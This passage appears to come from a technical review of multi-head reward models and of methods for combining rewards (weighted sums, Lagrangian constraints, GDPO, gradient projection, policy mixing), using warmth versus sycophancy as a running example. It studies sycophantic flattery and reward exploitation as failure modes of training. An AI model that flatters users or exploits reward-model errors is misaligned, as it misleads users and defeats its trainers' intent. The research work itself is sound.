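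Other developers can reuse heads like these without retraining them. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixed pairs of ArmoRM's scores, such as honesty and verbosity, to produce preferences for training a small policy. It then evaluated the policy on five of the 19 scores, three of which were not used in training.

ArmoRM saves compute by fitting linear heads to a frozen network, but that network learned its features from overall preferences. If it represents sympathy and agreement in the same way, as things that people like, no linear head can separate them.

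*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for looking inside reward models, reads the score at every layer and finds where the gap between two answers' scores first reaches half its final size. In Skywork, a reward model with a single head, that point is about 90% of the way through the network for every kind of pair. In ArmoRM, that point comes earlier on average and varies much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's prompt-dependent mixture of heads, but comparing two models cannot exclude other causes, such as their training data.

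### When ratings of different traits move together

The squared-error loss does not force a model to distinguish verbosity from quality, even when the model has a separate verbosity head, though Wang and colleagues argue that such a head helps. With a frozen network, as in ArmoRM, the regression for each head is independent of the others. If raters gave long answers higher marks for helpfulness, the helpfulness head will reward length with or without a verbosity head. The ratings themselves must therefore separate helpfulness from length.

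The table shows how strongly each attribute correlated with helpfulness in the two datasets. The last column shows how much raters agreed in the final HelpSteer2 data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
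| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Verbosity ratings are almost unrelated to helpfulness ratings, so a regression can learn the two separately. Correctness ratings, however, have a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness ratings, so a correctness head trained on them is close to a second helpfulness head. Helpfulness accounts for 89% of the variance in correctness, and some of the remaining 11% must be noise because raters do not agree perfectly.

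Careful raters could also produce this correlation, because correct answers really are more helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the link grew stronger because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, which left factual accuracy as the main difference between them. But a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating, could produce the same correlation. Distinguishing the two explanations requires answers that are high in one trait and low in the other, and a dataset of ordinary model answers may contain few of those.

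The five attributes don't include warmth or sycophancy, but the same problem would arise if they did. Suppose raters enjoy hearing that they are right, and half of what they record as warmth is this pleasure. The warmth head then scores B at 1, A and D at 0.5, and C at 0. In the antibiotics example, training on this head alone brings both warmth and sycophancy to 67%. A pure warmth head would produce more warmth and less sycophancy.

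Subtracting an accurate sycophancy score lowers sycophancy to 21%, but warmth reaches only 43%, compared with 60% when both heads are accurate. The subtraction cancels the unwanted reward for agreement, but A still gets only half the reward it should.

### Splitting one preference signal into two heads

Ratings for each trait are expensive, and most preference data record only a winner. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained two heads on such data, one for length and one for everything else, which they called quality. Their ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two scores:

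$$-\log \sigma\Big(r^{Q}(x,y_w) + r^{L}(x,y_w) - r^{Q}(x,y_l) - r^{L}(x,y_l)\Big)$$

This loss determines only the sum. Any part of the reward could move from one head to the other without changing it, so a further loss has to settle the division. With $L(y)$ as the number of tokens in an answer and $\rho$ as the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over a training batch, the second loss is

$$\big|\rho(r^{Q}, L)\big| - \rho(r^{L}, L)$$

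The second term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third term, $|w_Q^{\top} w_L|$, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards being orthogonal (at right angles). The trainer normalises the weights because otherwise the quality head could satisfy both extra terms by shrinking to zero. After training, reinforcement learning uses only the quality head.

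Chen and colleagues trained the heads on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of human-written and human-ranked conversations, with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the base model. The reward's Kendall rank correlation with length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. They then trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms. When answers averaged at least 210 tokens, policies trained on the quality head won more comparisons than policies of the same average length trained on an ordinary reward. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and eight students who rated a smaller sample also preferred the policies trained on the quality head.

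The comparison at equal length is important because GPT-4 itself tends to rate long answers higher. A simpler remedy, subtracting a penalty proportional to length from an ordinary reward, also helped, but less than the separate head did.

The quality head was still far from indifferent to length, as its accuracy on two kinds of test pair shows.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
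|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Correlation loss only | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Correlation loss and orthogonality | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. From these figures, the final quality head must have chosen the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The quality head's correlation with length was still close to zero. This is possible because a batch mixes answers to many prompts, and a head can have no correlation with length across the batch but still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Preferences between answers to the same prompt matter more for reinforcement learning, since methods such as GRPO score each answer against others to the same prompt.

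### Why orthogonal heads can still correlate

The orthogonality term sounds like a guarantee that the heads measure different things. It isn't one. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the entries of $h$ over some set of answers, the covariance of the two scores is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r^{Q}, r^{L}) = w_Q^{\top}\, \Sigma\, w_L$$

Orthogonal weight vectors are guaranteed to give uncorrelated scores only if the entries of $h$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there is no reason to expect this of a language model's internal state. For example, $h$ might have just two entries, one that tracks warmth and one that tracks agreement, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are orthogonal, but the scores they produce also have a correlation of 0.8. To get a score that is uncorrelated with the first, a trainer needs weights such as $(-0.8, 1)$,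 which are not orthogonal to $(1, 0)$.

In ODIN, most of the reduction in rank correlation came from the correlation loss, which brought it to −0.04 on its own. Adding the orthogonality term changed it only slightly, to 0.01. Chen and colleagues report that adding the term also led to better policies, so it may still be useful in training.

Uncorrelated scores are not always the right aim. If warm answers in the data are sycophantic more often than other answers, accurate heads for warmth and sycophancy should correlate. Forcing the correlation to zero would make at least one head inaccurate, for instance by giving warm answers too low a warmth score.

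### Sycophancy needs a label that depends on the truth

The correlation loss works for length because a program can count tokens. More generally, Chen and colleagues say that the trainer needs a direct measurement for every head except one, which receives whatever is left over. To remove sycophancy in the same way, a trainer would have to replace $L(y)$ with a measurement of sycophancy. Counting phrases such as "you're right" would be a poor substitute, because responses would then lose credit from the quality head for agreeing with users who are right.

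In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran into this problem when they trained a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to recognise sycophancy inside an existing reward model. The probe works like an additional head, but it can read from a middle layer rather than the last one. One of their datasets contained opinions about language research, with every agreement labelled as sycophantic. A probe trained on this dataset alone marked any agreement as sycophantic, including agreement that the earth is round.

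They therefore added questions with known answers, in which a user calls a film review positive or negative and asks whether the assistant agrees. They labelled an answer sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong, and used only reviews that a Llama 2 model classified correctly when the user gave no opinion. Two further datasets contained open questions and feedback on poems. They used just under 400 examples in total, and the probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

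The score from the probe, $S$, then enters the reward as a penalty:

$$\hat{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\, S(x,y)$$

To set $\lambda$, Papadatos and Freedman generated 32 answers to each prompt in a set. They picked the value at which the penalty varied 75% as much as the original reward among answers to the same prompt, so the original reward still had more influence on which answer was chosen.

In the sycophancy test, the model gave feedback on the same poem three times: with no stated opinion from the user, after "I really like the poem", and after "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 judged whether stating an opinion had made the feedback more positive. For Starling-LM, a chat model trained with reinforcement learning, feedback was more positive in 70% of cases when the user liked the poem and in 7% when the user disliked it. This 63-point gap measures sycophancy, because a model that ignored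 the user's taste would have a gap near zero.

To test the penalty, they had another model, OpenChat-3.5, write up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest reward. With UltraRM, a reward model trained on both human and synthetic preferences, choosing from more answers widened the gap without the penalty and narrowed it with the penalty. With a second reward model, Starling-RM, this method reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further. Some reward models therefore have no preference for sycophantic feedback to correct, so a developer should check for one before adding a penalty.

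Choosing among 32 answers is a mild form of optimisation, and the researchers did not train a policy against the penalty. They also left for later work the question of how much the penalty reduces overall quality. For a developer who wants more warmth, another concern is that the probe may penalise warm answers that are honest. The non-sycophantic feedback on poems was always neutral in tone, while the sycophantic examples included both praise and harsh comments. The probe therefore can't have learned simply to penalise kindness, but it may have learned to penalise emotional language of either sort.

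### Editing a reward model after training

A penalty leaves the original reward unchanged and adds a second term to offset it. A developer can also change the weights of the reward head itself. Liu and colleagues describe earlier methods of this kind as removing the direction associated with one bias that the developer has named in advance. Their own method, BiasReducer, prepares edits for seven attributes and selects among them for each new dataset. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy, and the use of emoji and exclamation marks.

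The first step is to build a detector for each attribute. Liu and colleagues took 53,678 preference pairs and trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct the difference between the two internal states in each pair. They reserved one number in the compressed version for each attribute and made it track a measurement of the text, such as a word count. For every attribute except hedging, they also used rewrites that deliberately raised or lowered it.

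The second step changes the weights. If $z_a$ is the detector's output for attribute $a$, the covariance $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$ is the direction in which the internal state moves as the attribute increases. The edit removes some of the reward weights $w$ along that direction:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w^{\top} C_a}{C_a^{\top} C_a}\, C_a$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the edited reward has no covariance with the detector on the training data. Smaller values remove part of the covariance, and values above 1 reverse the original preference. For each attribute, the method tests twelve values from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by at most 2 percentage points.

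This direction addresses the weakness of orthogonal weights because it accounts for the covariance of the internal state. Liu and colleagues compared it with the direction their network uses to reconstruct each attribute. Single edits along the covariance direction raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on three benchmarks, while edits along the reconstruction direction raised it by at most 0.6 points.

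In the last step, the method ranks the attributes for a new dataset by how strongly the reward varies with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores. This step needs answers from the dataset but no preference labels. One version applies only the highest-ranked edit, and the other combines up to four. The table shows average accuracy over five reward models and includes a baseline that retrains each model on additional preference pairs.

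| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is the least informative. That benchmark contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, so a high score doesn't show whether a bias was removed or reversed. On JudgeBiasBench, retraining did better than editing for two of the five models.

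Liu and colleagues also used the original and edited versions of one reward model, Mistral-7B, to train two policies with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the policies' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Too verbose | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% |
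| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% |

The edited reward clearly reduced verbosity without lowering quality. The evidence that it reduced sycophancy is weaker. The two rewards differ by four answers out of 100 on Qwen, which could easily be chance, and by eight on Llama, which is borderline. The edited reward also combined corrections for several attributes, so the fall in sycophancy may not have come from the sycophancy edit. Liu and colleagues did not measure warmth.

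### Whether the sycophancy edit removes sycophancy

The same experiments suggest that the sycophancy edit may affect more than sycophancy. When Liu and colleagues applied it by itself to every dataset, accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict rose by 11.5 points for one reward model and 8.5 for another. They had selected that dataset's pairs for a conflict over length and formatting, without regard to agreement, so the edit probably also changed the models' style preferences. On Mistral-7B, the reward model in the GRPO experiment, the edit slightly lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks.

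On held-out data, the detectors' average correlation with the text measurements was 0.55, so removing a detector's influence on the reward can leave much of the attribute's influence in place. For sycophancy, measurement is the harder problem. BiasReducer measures each attribute with a fixed calculation on the text, which can find expressions of agreement or deference but cannot check whether the user's claim is true.

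The limit on lost accuracy can also preserve the bias that the method is meant to remove. If the people who supplied the preferences liked agreement, removing the reward for agreement will make the reward model worse at predicting their choices. The method will then make a weaker edit, or none.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) examined when a bias can be separated from real preferences. They trained a network to divide its representation of the text into a part that depends on a known sign of the bias and a part that does not. They then used only the second part as input to a new reward model, rather than editing an existing one.

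In their sycophancy test, they added "Yes, you are right" to some training answers, so that the phrase usually accompanied a correct answer. They then varied how often the phrase accompanied a correct answer in the test data. In the worst case, their model ranked 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. The models in this test were small, and the inserted phrase is as easy to detect as length.

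They also proved a result for the harder case where no one can supply a sign of the bias. If different raters have different biases, a learner can in principle recover the considerations that all of them share and treat the rest as bias. But this fails for any bias that every rater has, because nothing in the ratings distinguishes it from a real preference. Sycophancy may well be such a bias, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments consistently preferred answers that took their side. If so, adding more raters of the same sort would not help a sycophancy head, and its labels would have to come from a source other than preferences, such as questions with known answers, as in Papadatos and Freedman's film reviews.

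## Combining several rewards into one training signal

Reward heads give each answer several scores, but training can move the policy's weights in only one direction at a time, so the trainer has to combine the scores at some point. Trainers usually add them up, but sometimes they combine advantages, gradients or whole policies instead. The choice determines how much more sycophantic a model may become for a given gain in warmth, even if the developer never considers this tradeoff.

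### The weighted sum

The simplest method gives each trait $j$ a weight $w_j$ and adds up the scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y)$$

The result is an ordinary scalar reward, so the earlier formula for the best policy, with its factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, still applies.

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of its head's scores. If warmth scores run from 0 to 10 and sycophancy scores from 0 to 1, equal weights make warmth count ten times as much. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that weights are an unreliable control because learned rewards differ in scale, distribution and calibration.

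Even when the reward heads are perfectly calibrated, we still have to choose how to combine their scores. The four answers to the antibiotics prompt, scored by accurate heads, illustrate this.

| Answer | Warmth | Sycophancy | Warmth − sycophancy | Warmth − 2 × sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm, corrects the error) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (warm, endorses the error) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C (cool, corrects the error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
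| D (cool, endorses the error) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

With equal weights, the warm, sycophantic answer B ties with the cool, truthful answer C, so training never changes the ratio between them. In the starting mix used earlier (10% A, 20% B, 60% C, 10% D), two answers drawn at random are a B and a C 24% of the time, and an A and a D only 2% of the time. Equal weights therefore cannot rank 12 of every 13 pairs that differ in both traits.

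Doubling the weight on sycophancy ranks C above B. With $\beta = 0.5$, sycophancy then falls from 30% to 2% and warmth rises to 56%, compared with 14% and 60% under equal weights. A weight below 1 would rank B above C. Making the heads more accurate cannot determine the right weight, because that depends on how much warmth the developer would give up to avoid an endorsed falsehood.

Before training anything, a developer can check how often two rewards rank answers differently. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) does this by scoring the starting model's answers with both reward models and counting how often they put a pair in the same order. In one summarisation task, the two rankings barely differed, and even training a separate policy for each weighting produced only a slight spread of results. The choice of weights matters little in such cases, but a great deal when most pairs look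 like B and C.

### The cost of holding a correlated trait still

The next illustration treats warmth and sycophancy as continuous scores. Suppose that, across the starting model's answers to a prompt, both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. Multiplying a Gaussian density by the exponential of a weighted sum moves its centre and leaves its shape unchanged. The average scores therefore change by

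$$\begin{pmatrix}\Delta_{\text{warmth}}\\ \Delta_{\text{sycophancy}}\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{warmth}}\\ w_{\text{sycophancy}}\end{pmatrix}$$

| Weight on warmth | Weight on sycophancy | Change in warmth | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1/\beta$ | $0.6/\beta$ |
| 1 | −0.6 | $0.64/\beta$ | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | $0.4/\beta$ | $-0.4/\beta$ |

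When sycophancy has a weight of zero in the combined reward, it still rises, as it did in the antibiotics example, by 60% of the gain in warmth. A penalty of 0.6 on sycophancy stops this rise but also removes 36% of the gain in warmth.

The trainer can recover that warmth by lowering $\beta$, but the policy then moves further from the starting model. Raising warmth by one standard deviation takes a KL divergence of 0.50 if sycophancy can rise and 0.78 if it has to stay level. The ratio between the two is $1/(1-0.6^2)$, or 1.56, where 0.6 is the correlation between the traits. With a correlation of 0.9, the ratio would be 5.3. Training can therefore separate strongly correlated traits in principle, but the policy has to produce responses that the starting model rarely produces and that the reward model has seen few examples of.

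More generally, for a small change in the policy, the penalty that keeps sycophancy constant is the covariance of the two traits divided by the variance of sycophancy. In the antibiotics example, this rule gives 0.52, close to the exact value of 0.51 for $\beta = 0.5$. Real traits may not keep the same correlation during training as they do in this Gaussian case, so a penalty that is correct at the start may later be too weak or too strong.

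### A limit with a learned multiplier

Instead of fixing the penalty, a developer can fix the amount of sycophancy to allow and let training find the penalty. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced this approach to language models for helpfulness and harm. It uses a reward model trained on preferences about helpfulness and a separate cost model trained on preferences about harmfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the objective as

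$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $c$ is the cost and $d$ is the limit on its average. To train with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, the trainer replaces the reward with $r - \lambda(c - d)$, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out. The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty weight that training adjusts.

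Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also process images, gives the second step as

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $J_C$ is the policy's average cost, measured so that zero corresponds to the limit. A moving average of the cost model's recent scores estimates $J_C$. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, and updating its logarithm keeps it positive. Both methods also divide the combined loss by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge updates.

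In the antibiotics example, the reward could be warmth and the cost sycophancy, with sycophancy limited to its starting rate of 30%. Without the division by $1+\lambda$, a multiplier of 0.3 would give a sycophancy rate of 39%, so the multiplier would rise. At 0.8, the rate would be 19%, so the multiplier would fall. It would settle at 0.51, which is the minimal correction of Shapira and colleagues, with warmth at 67%. A limit of 10% would raise the multiplier to 1.18 and lower warmth to 59%.

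A constraint therefore breaks the tie between B and C, but not always in favour of the truthful answer. Under the 30% limit, the multiplier is below 1 and B still scores higher than C, while under the 10% limit C scores higher. Constraints help the developer because a limit on sycophancy is easier to choose and check than an exchange rate between two scores.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it by correcting users firmly on some prompts and flattering them on others. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports that later variants address this weakness. One requires high confidence that the limit holds, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. The cost model can also be wrong. In *BeaverTails* (2023), Safe RLHF training of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, lowered the costs of its answers to prompts designed to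 provoke harmful responses. But a fixed cost model scored those answers, so the result shows that the constraint lowered the score, not that people would judge the answers safer.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds up the rewards before comparing the answers in a group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind BiasReducer, found in *GDPO* that this discards information. In their example, a group contains two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 0 or 1.

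Suppose one reward is for warmth and the other for not being sycophantic. Answer D then totals 0, B totals 1 and A totals 2. A group of D and B has total rewards (0, 1), while a group of D and A has (0, 2). GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, because its normalisation removes the size of the gap. Training pushes towards B as hard as it pushes towards A, although A earns both rewards and B only one. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, so their advantages are ±0.71.)

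Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{r_{j,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{j,1},\dots,r_{j,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{j,1},\dots,r_{j,G})}$$

It then normalises these sums across the whole training batch so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this normalisation, B gets an advantage of +1 when paired with D, and A gets +2 when paired with D.

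GDPO does not break the earlier tie between B and C. In a group with one each of A, B, C and D, the normalised warmth scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the normalised scores for not being sycophantic are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2.

In other groups, the tie breaks for a reason the developer didn't choose, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a rarer trait more influence. If 8 of 16 answers are warm and only 1 is sycophantic, warmth adds 2.0 to an answer's score and sycophancy subtracts 4.1, so a B scores below a C. If the counts are reversed, the B scores above the C. Normalisation can also amplify noise. When the user states no belief, scores from a learned sycophancy head may differ only because of error, and normalisation stretches those errors to the same spread as the real differences in warmth.

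### How much separate normalisation helps

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. One reward scored the output's format from 0 to 1, and the other scored its correctness from −3 to 3. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains on a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for formatting.

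Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, but in the same experiment it left correct formatting at 0%. More distinct advantages therefore don't fully explain GDPO's success. Balancing the scales of the rewards may be more important, since differences in the correctness reward could be up to six times as large as differences in the format reward.

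Other evidence also suggests that the scale of each reward matters. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for agreement between sampled answers and another for the model's confidence. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) report that normalising each reward separately worked better than GRPO for image captions, with continuous rewards for correctness, coverage and language.

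Results are less favourable to GDPO in work by groups that used it only as a baseline. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO on helpfulness and safety and on mathematics, and *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on code. The table also includes comparisons by Liang and colleagues.

| Test | Compared by | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | Fang and colleagues | 5.11 | 5.17 |
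| Harmlessness score | Fang and colleagues | 6.41 | 6.44 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | Fang and colleagues | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Code, passes all tests (mean of four model sizes) | Hu and colleagues | 38.0% | 38.4% |
| ScienceQA, correct and well formatted (mean of three models) | Liang and colleagues | 71.3% | 72.4% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness on Alpaca prompts | Liang and colleagues | 3.26 | 3.20 |

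Most of these differences are small, and two favour GRPO. Separate normalisation is a reasonable precaution when reward heads have very different scales, but it isn't a general solution to competing rewards.

Hu and colleagues also explain how correlations between rewards affect GRPO. The variance of a sum of two rewards is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1+r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2)$$

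GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which is smaller when the rewards oppose each other, so the advantages are larger. In the Gaussian illustration, warmth minus sycophancy has a standard deviation of 0.89, compared with 1.41 if the traits were independent. The same difference in total reward therefore produces an advantage 1.6 times as large. Any error in the reward heads is amplified by the same factor, which is a particular risk if most answers in a group are B or C and their true totals are equal.

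### Making one reward depend on another

Weights can also fail when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On the smallest model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. On a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

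They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
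| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under GDPO, the conditional reward turned a loss of accuracy into a small gain but led to more long answers. The test has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance, but Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their mathematics experiment. GRPO with ordinary rewards reduced their starting model's accuracy from 65.5% to 60.7%. When they compared lengths only among correct answers and added the gradients of the two objectives, accuracy was 66.0%. This method shortened answers from 3,165 tokens to 2,400, while GRPO shortened them to 1,568.

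A developer could similarly reward warmth only in answers that are not sycophantic. If an answer earns one point for avoiding sycophancy and, only then, a second for warmth, A scores 2, C scores 1, and B and D score 0. This ranks the truthful answer above the warm, sycophantic one without a large weight. It also increases the reward gained from undetected sycophancy, because a warm answer that the sycophancy head wrongly passes now gains both points. The experiments on length could check correctness exactly, but there is usually no exact check for sycophancy.

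### When gradients conflict

The methods so far combine scores before computing an update. A trainer can also compute a separate gradient for each reward and see whether they agree. Let $J_j(\theta)$ be the average reward for trait $j$ when the policy has weights $\theta$, and let $g_j = \nabla_\theta J_j$ be the direction that increases it fastest. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ along $g_1$ changes the other objective by approximately

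$$\Delta J_2 \approx \varepsilon\, g_1^{\top} g_2$$

The gradients conflict if this product, or equivalently the cosine of the angle between them, is negative. If $J_1$ is warmth and $J_2$ is the absence of sycophancy, a conflict means that a step along the warmth gradient alone would increase sycophancy. Gradient conflict is interference measured over a single step, on the prompts in that batch.

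One remedy removes the conflicting part. If avoiding sycophancy has priority and its gradient is $g_p$, the trainer replaces the warmth gradient $g_w$ with

$$\tilde g_w = g_w - \frac{g_p^{\top} g_w}{\|g_p\|^2}\, g_p$$

and updates the policy along $g_p + \tilde g_w$. If the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.6, the correction adds 0.6 of $g_p$ to the warmth gradient. This is the counterpart of the 0.6 penalty in the Gaussian illustration, except that the trainer recalculates it at every step. If neither objective has priority, each gradient loses the part that opposes the other.

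Fang and colleagues measured the angles between the helpfulness and safety gradients while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for both traits. The average cosine was positive through most of training. With their full method, the gradients conflicted only late in training, and the method applied the projection in 6.5% of updates on average. When the gradients agree, the method's other component reduces the influence of the longer one. They trained versions with and without each component.

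| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Projection of conflicts only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Balancing of agreeing gradients only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Both | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Nearly all the improvement came from balancing. No conflicts arose in the first two versions, so they were effectively the same algorithm and the gap between them is noise. The same reward models supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, and this experiment had no KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from exploiting errors in those models. The result also may not carry over to warmth and sycophancy, because the training prompts were general instructions, most of which can be answered in a way that is both helpful and harmless.

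Other papers measure conflict between advantages. *GD²PO* (2026) notes that positive and negative advantages can cancel when summed, even after GDPO normalises each reward separately. It discards answers whose rewards strongly disagree and gives less weight to prompts that produce many of them. *GPDPO* (2026) adopts GD²PO's conflict rate, the share of answers with both a positive and a negative advantage. In the group of A, B, C and D, that rate is 50%. Discarding the conflicted answers would leave only A and D, so the model would learn that A is better than D but nothing about B and C.

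*GPDPO* recovers some of the lost information by comparing pairs in which one answer is at least as good on every reward and better on one. This would place A above B and C, and both above D, but it would leave B and C unordered because each is better on one trait. Late in one training run, *GPDPO*'s average correctness reward was 1.63, compared with 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for *GD²PO*.

Gradient methods can also work without a reward model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) apply one directly to preference pairs in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. They point out that minimising a weighted sum of losses may miss an update that would improve every objective. They report better trade-offs on summarisation and safety than existing methods achieve.

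The type of training also affects the angles between gradients. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) analyses gradients from different tasks, not different traits. Under its assumptions, the gradient in supervised fine-tuning keeps a component that all answers share, which aligns the gradients of unrelated tasks. In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the shared component cancels. If the same holds for traits, reinforcement learning for warmth should change answers to unrelated prompts less than fine-tuning on warm text does.

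### Mixing policies instead of rewards

A developer can also train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards. *Rewarded soups* (2023) did this by averaging the networks' weights:

$$\theta = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \theta_k, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k = 1$$

Changing the coefficients $\alpha_k$ gives a different balance of traits without further training.

Liang and colleagues instead combine the policies' predictions for each token. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy $\pi_k^+$ for each reward and a single "negative" policy $\pi^-$ that learns to produce answers failing on any of the rewards. The combined policy is

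$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\prod_k \pi_k^+(y \mid x)^{\alpha_k}}{\pi^-(y \mid x)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The model adds the positive policies' scores for each possible next token, weighted by $\alpha_k$, and subtracts $\gamma$ times the negative policy's scores. The policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix, but with two rewards the model still has to process three versions of every token, which roughly triples memory and computation.

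On Alpaca prompts, PRISM scored 3.41 for helpfulness and harmlessness combined, compared with 3.26 for the best baseline. The gains on two safety datasets were 0.12 and 0.04. On ScienceQA, the smallest DeepSeek model gave a correct answer in the required format 68.5% of the time with PRISM and 58.0% with GDPO. For both Qwen models, PRISM's advantage over the best baseline was under 1 point. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, the result on each measure was best when the corresponding positive policy had a coefficient of 0.55 and the other two had 0.25, so the coefficients worked as a control after training.

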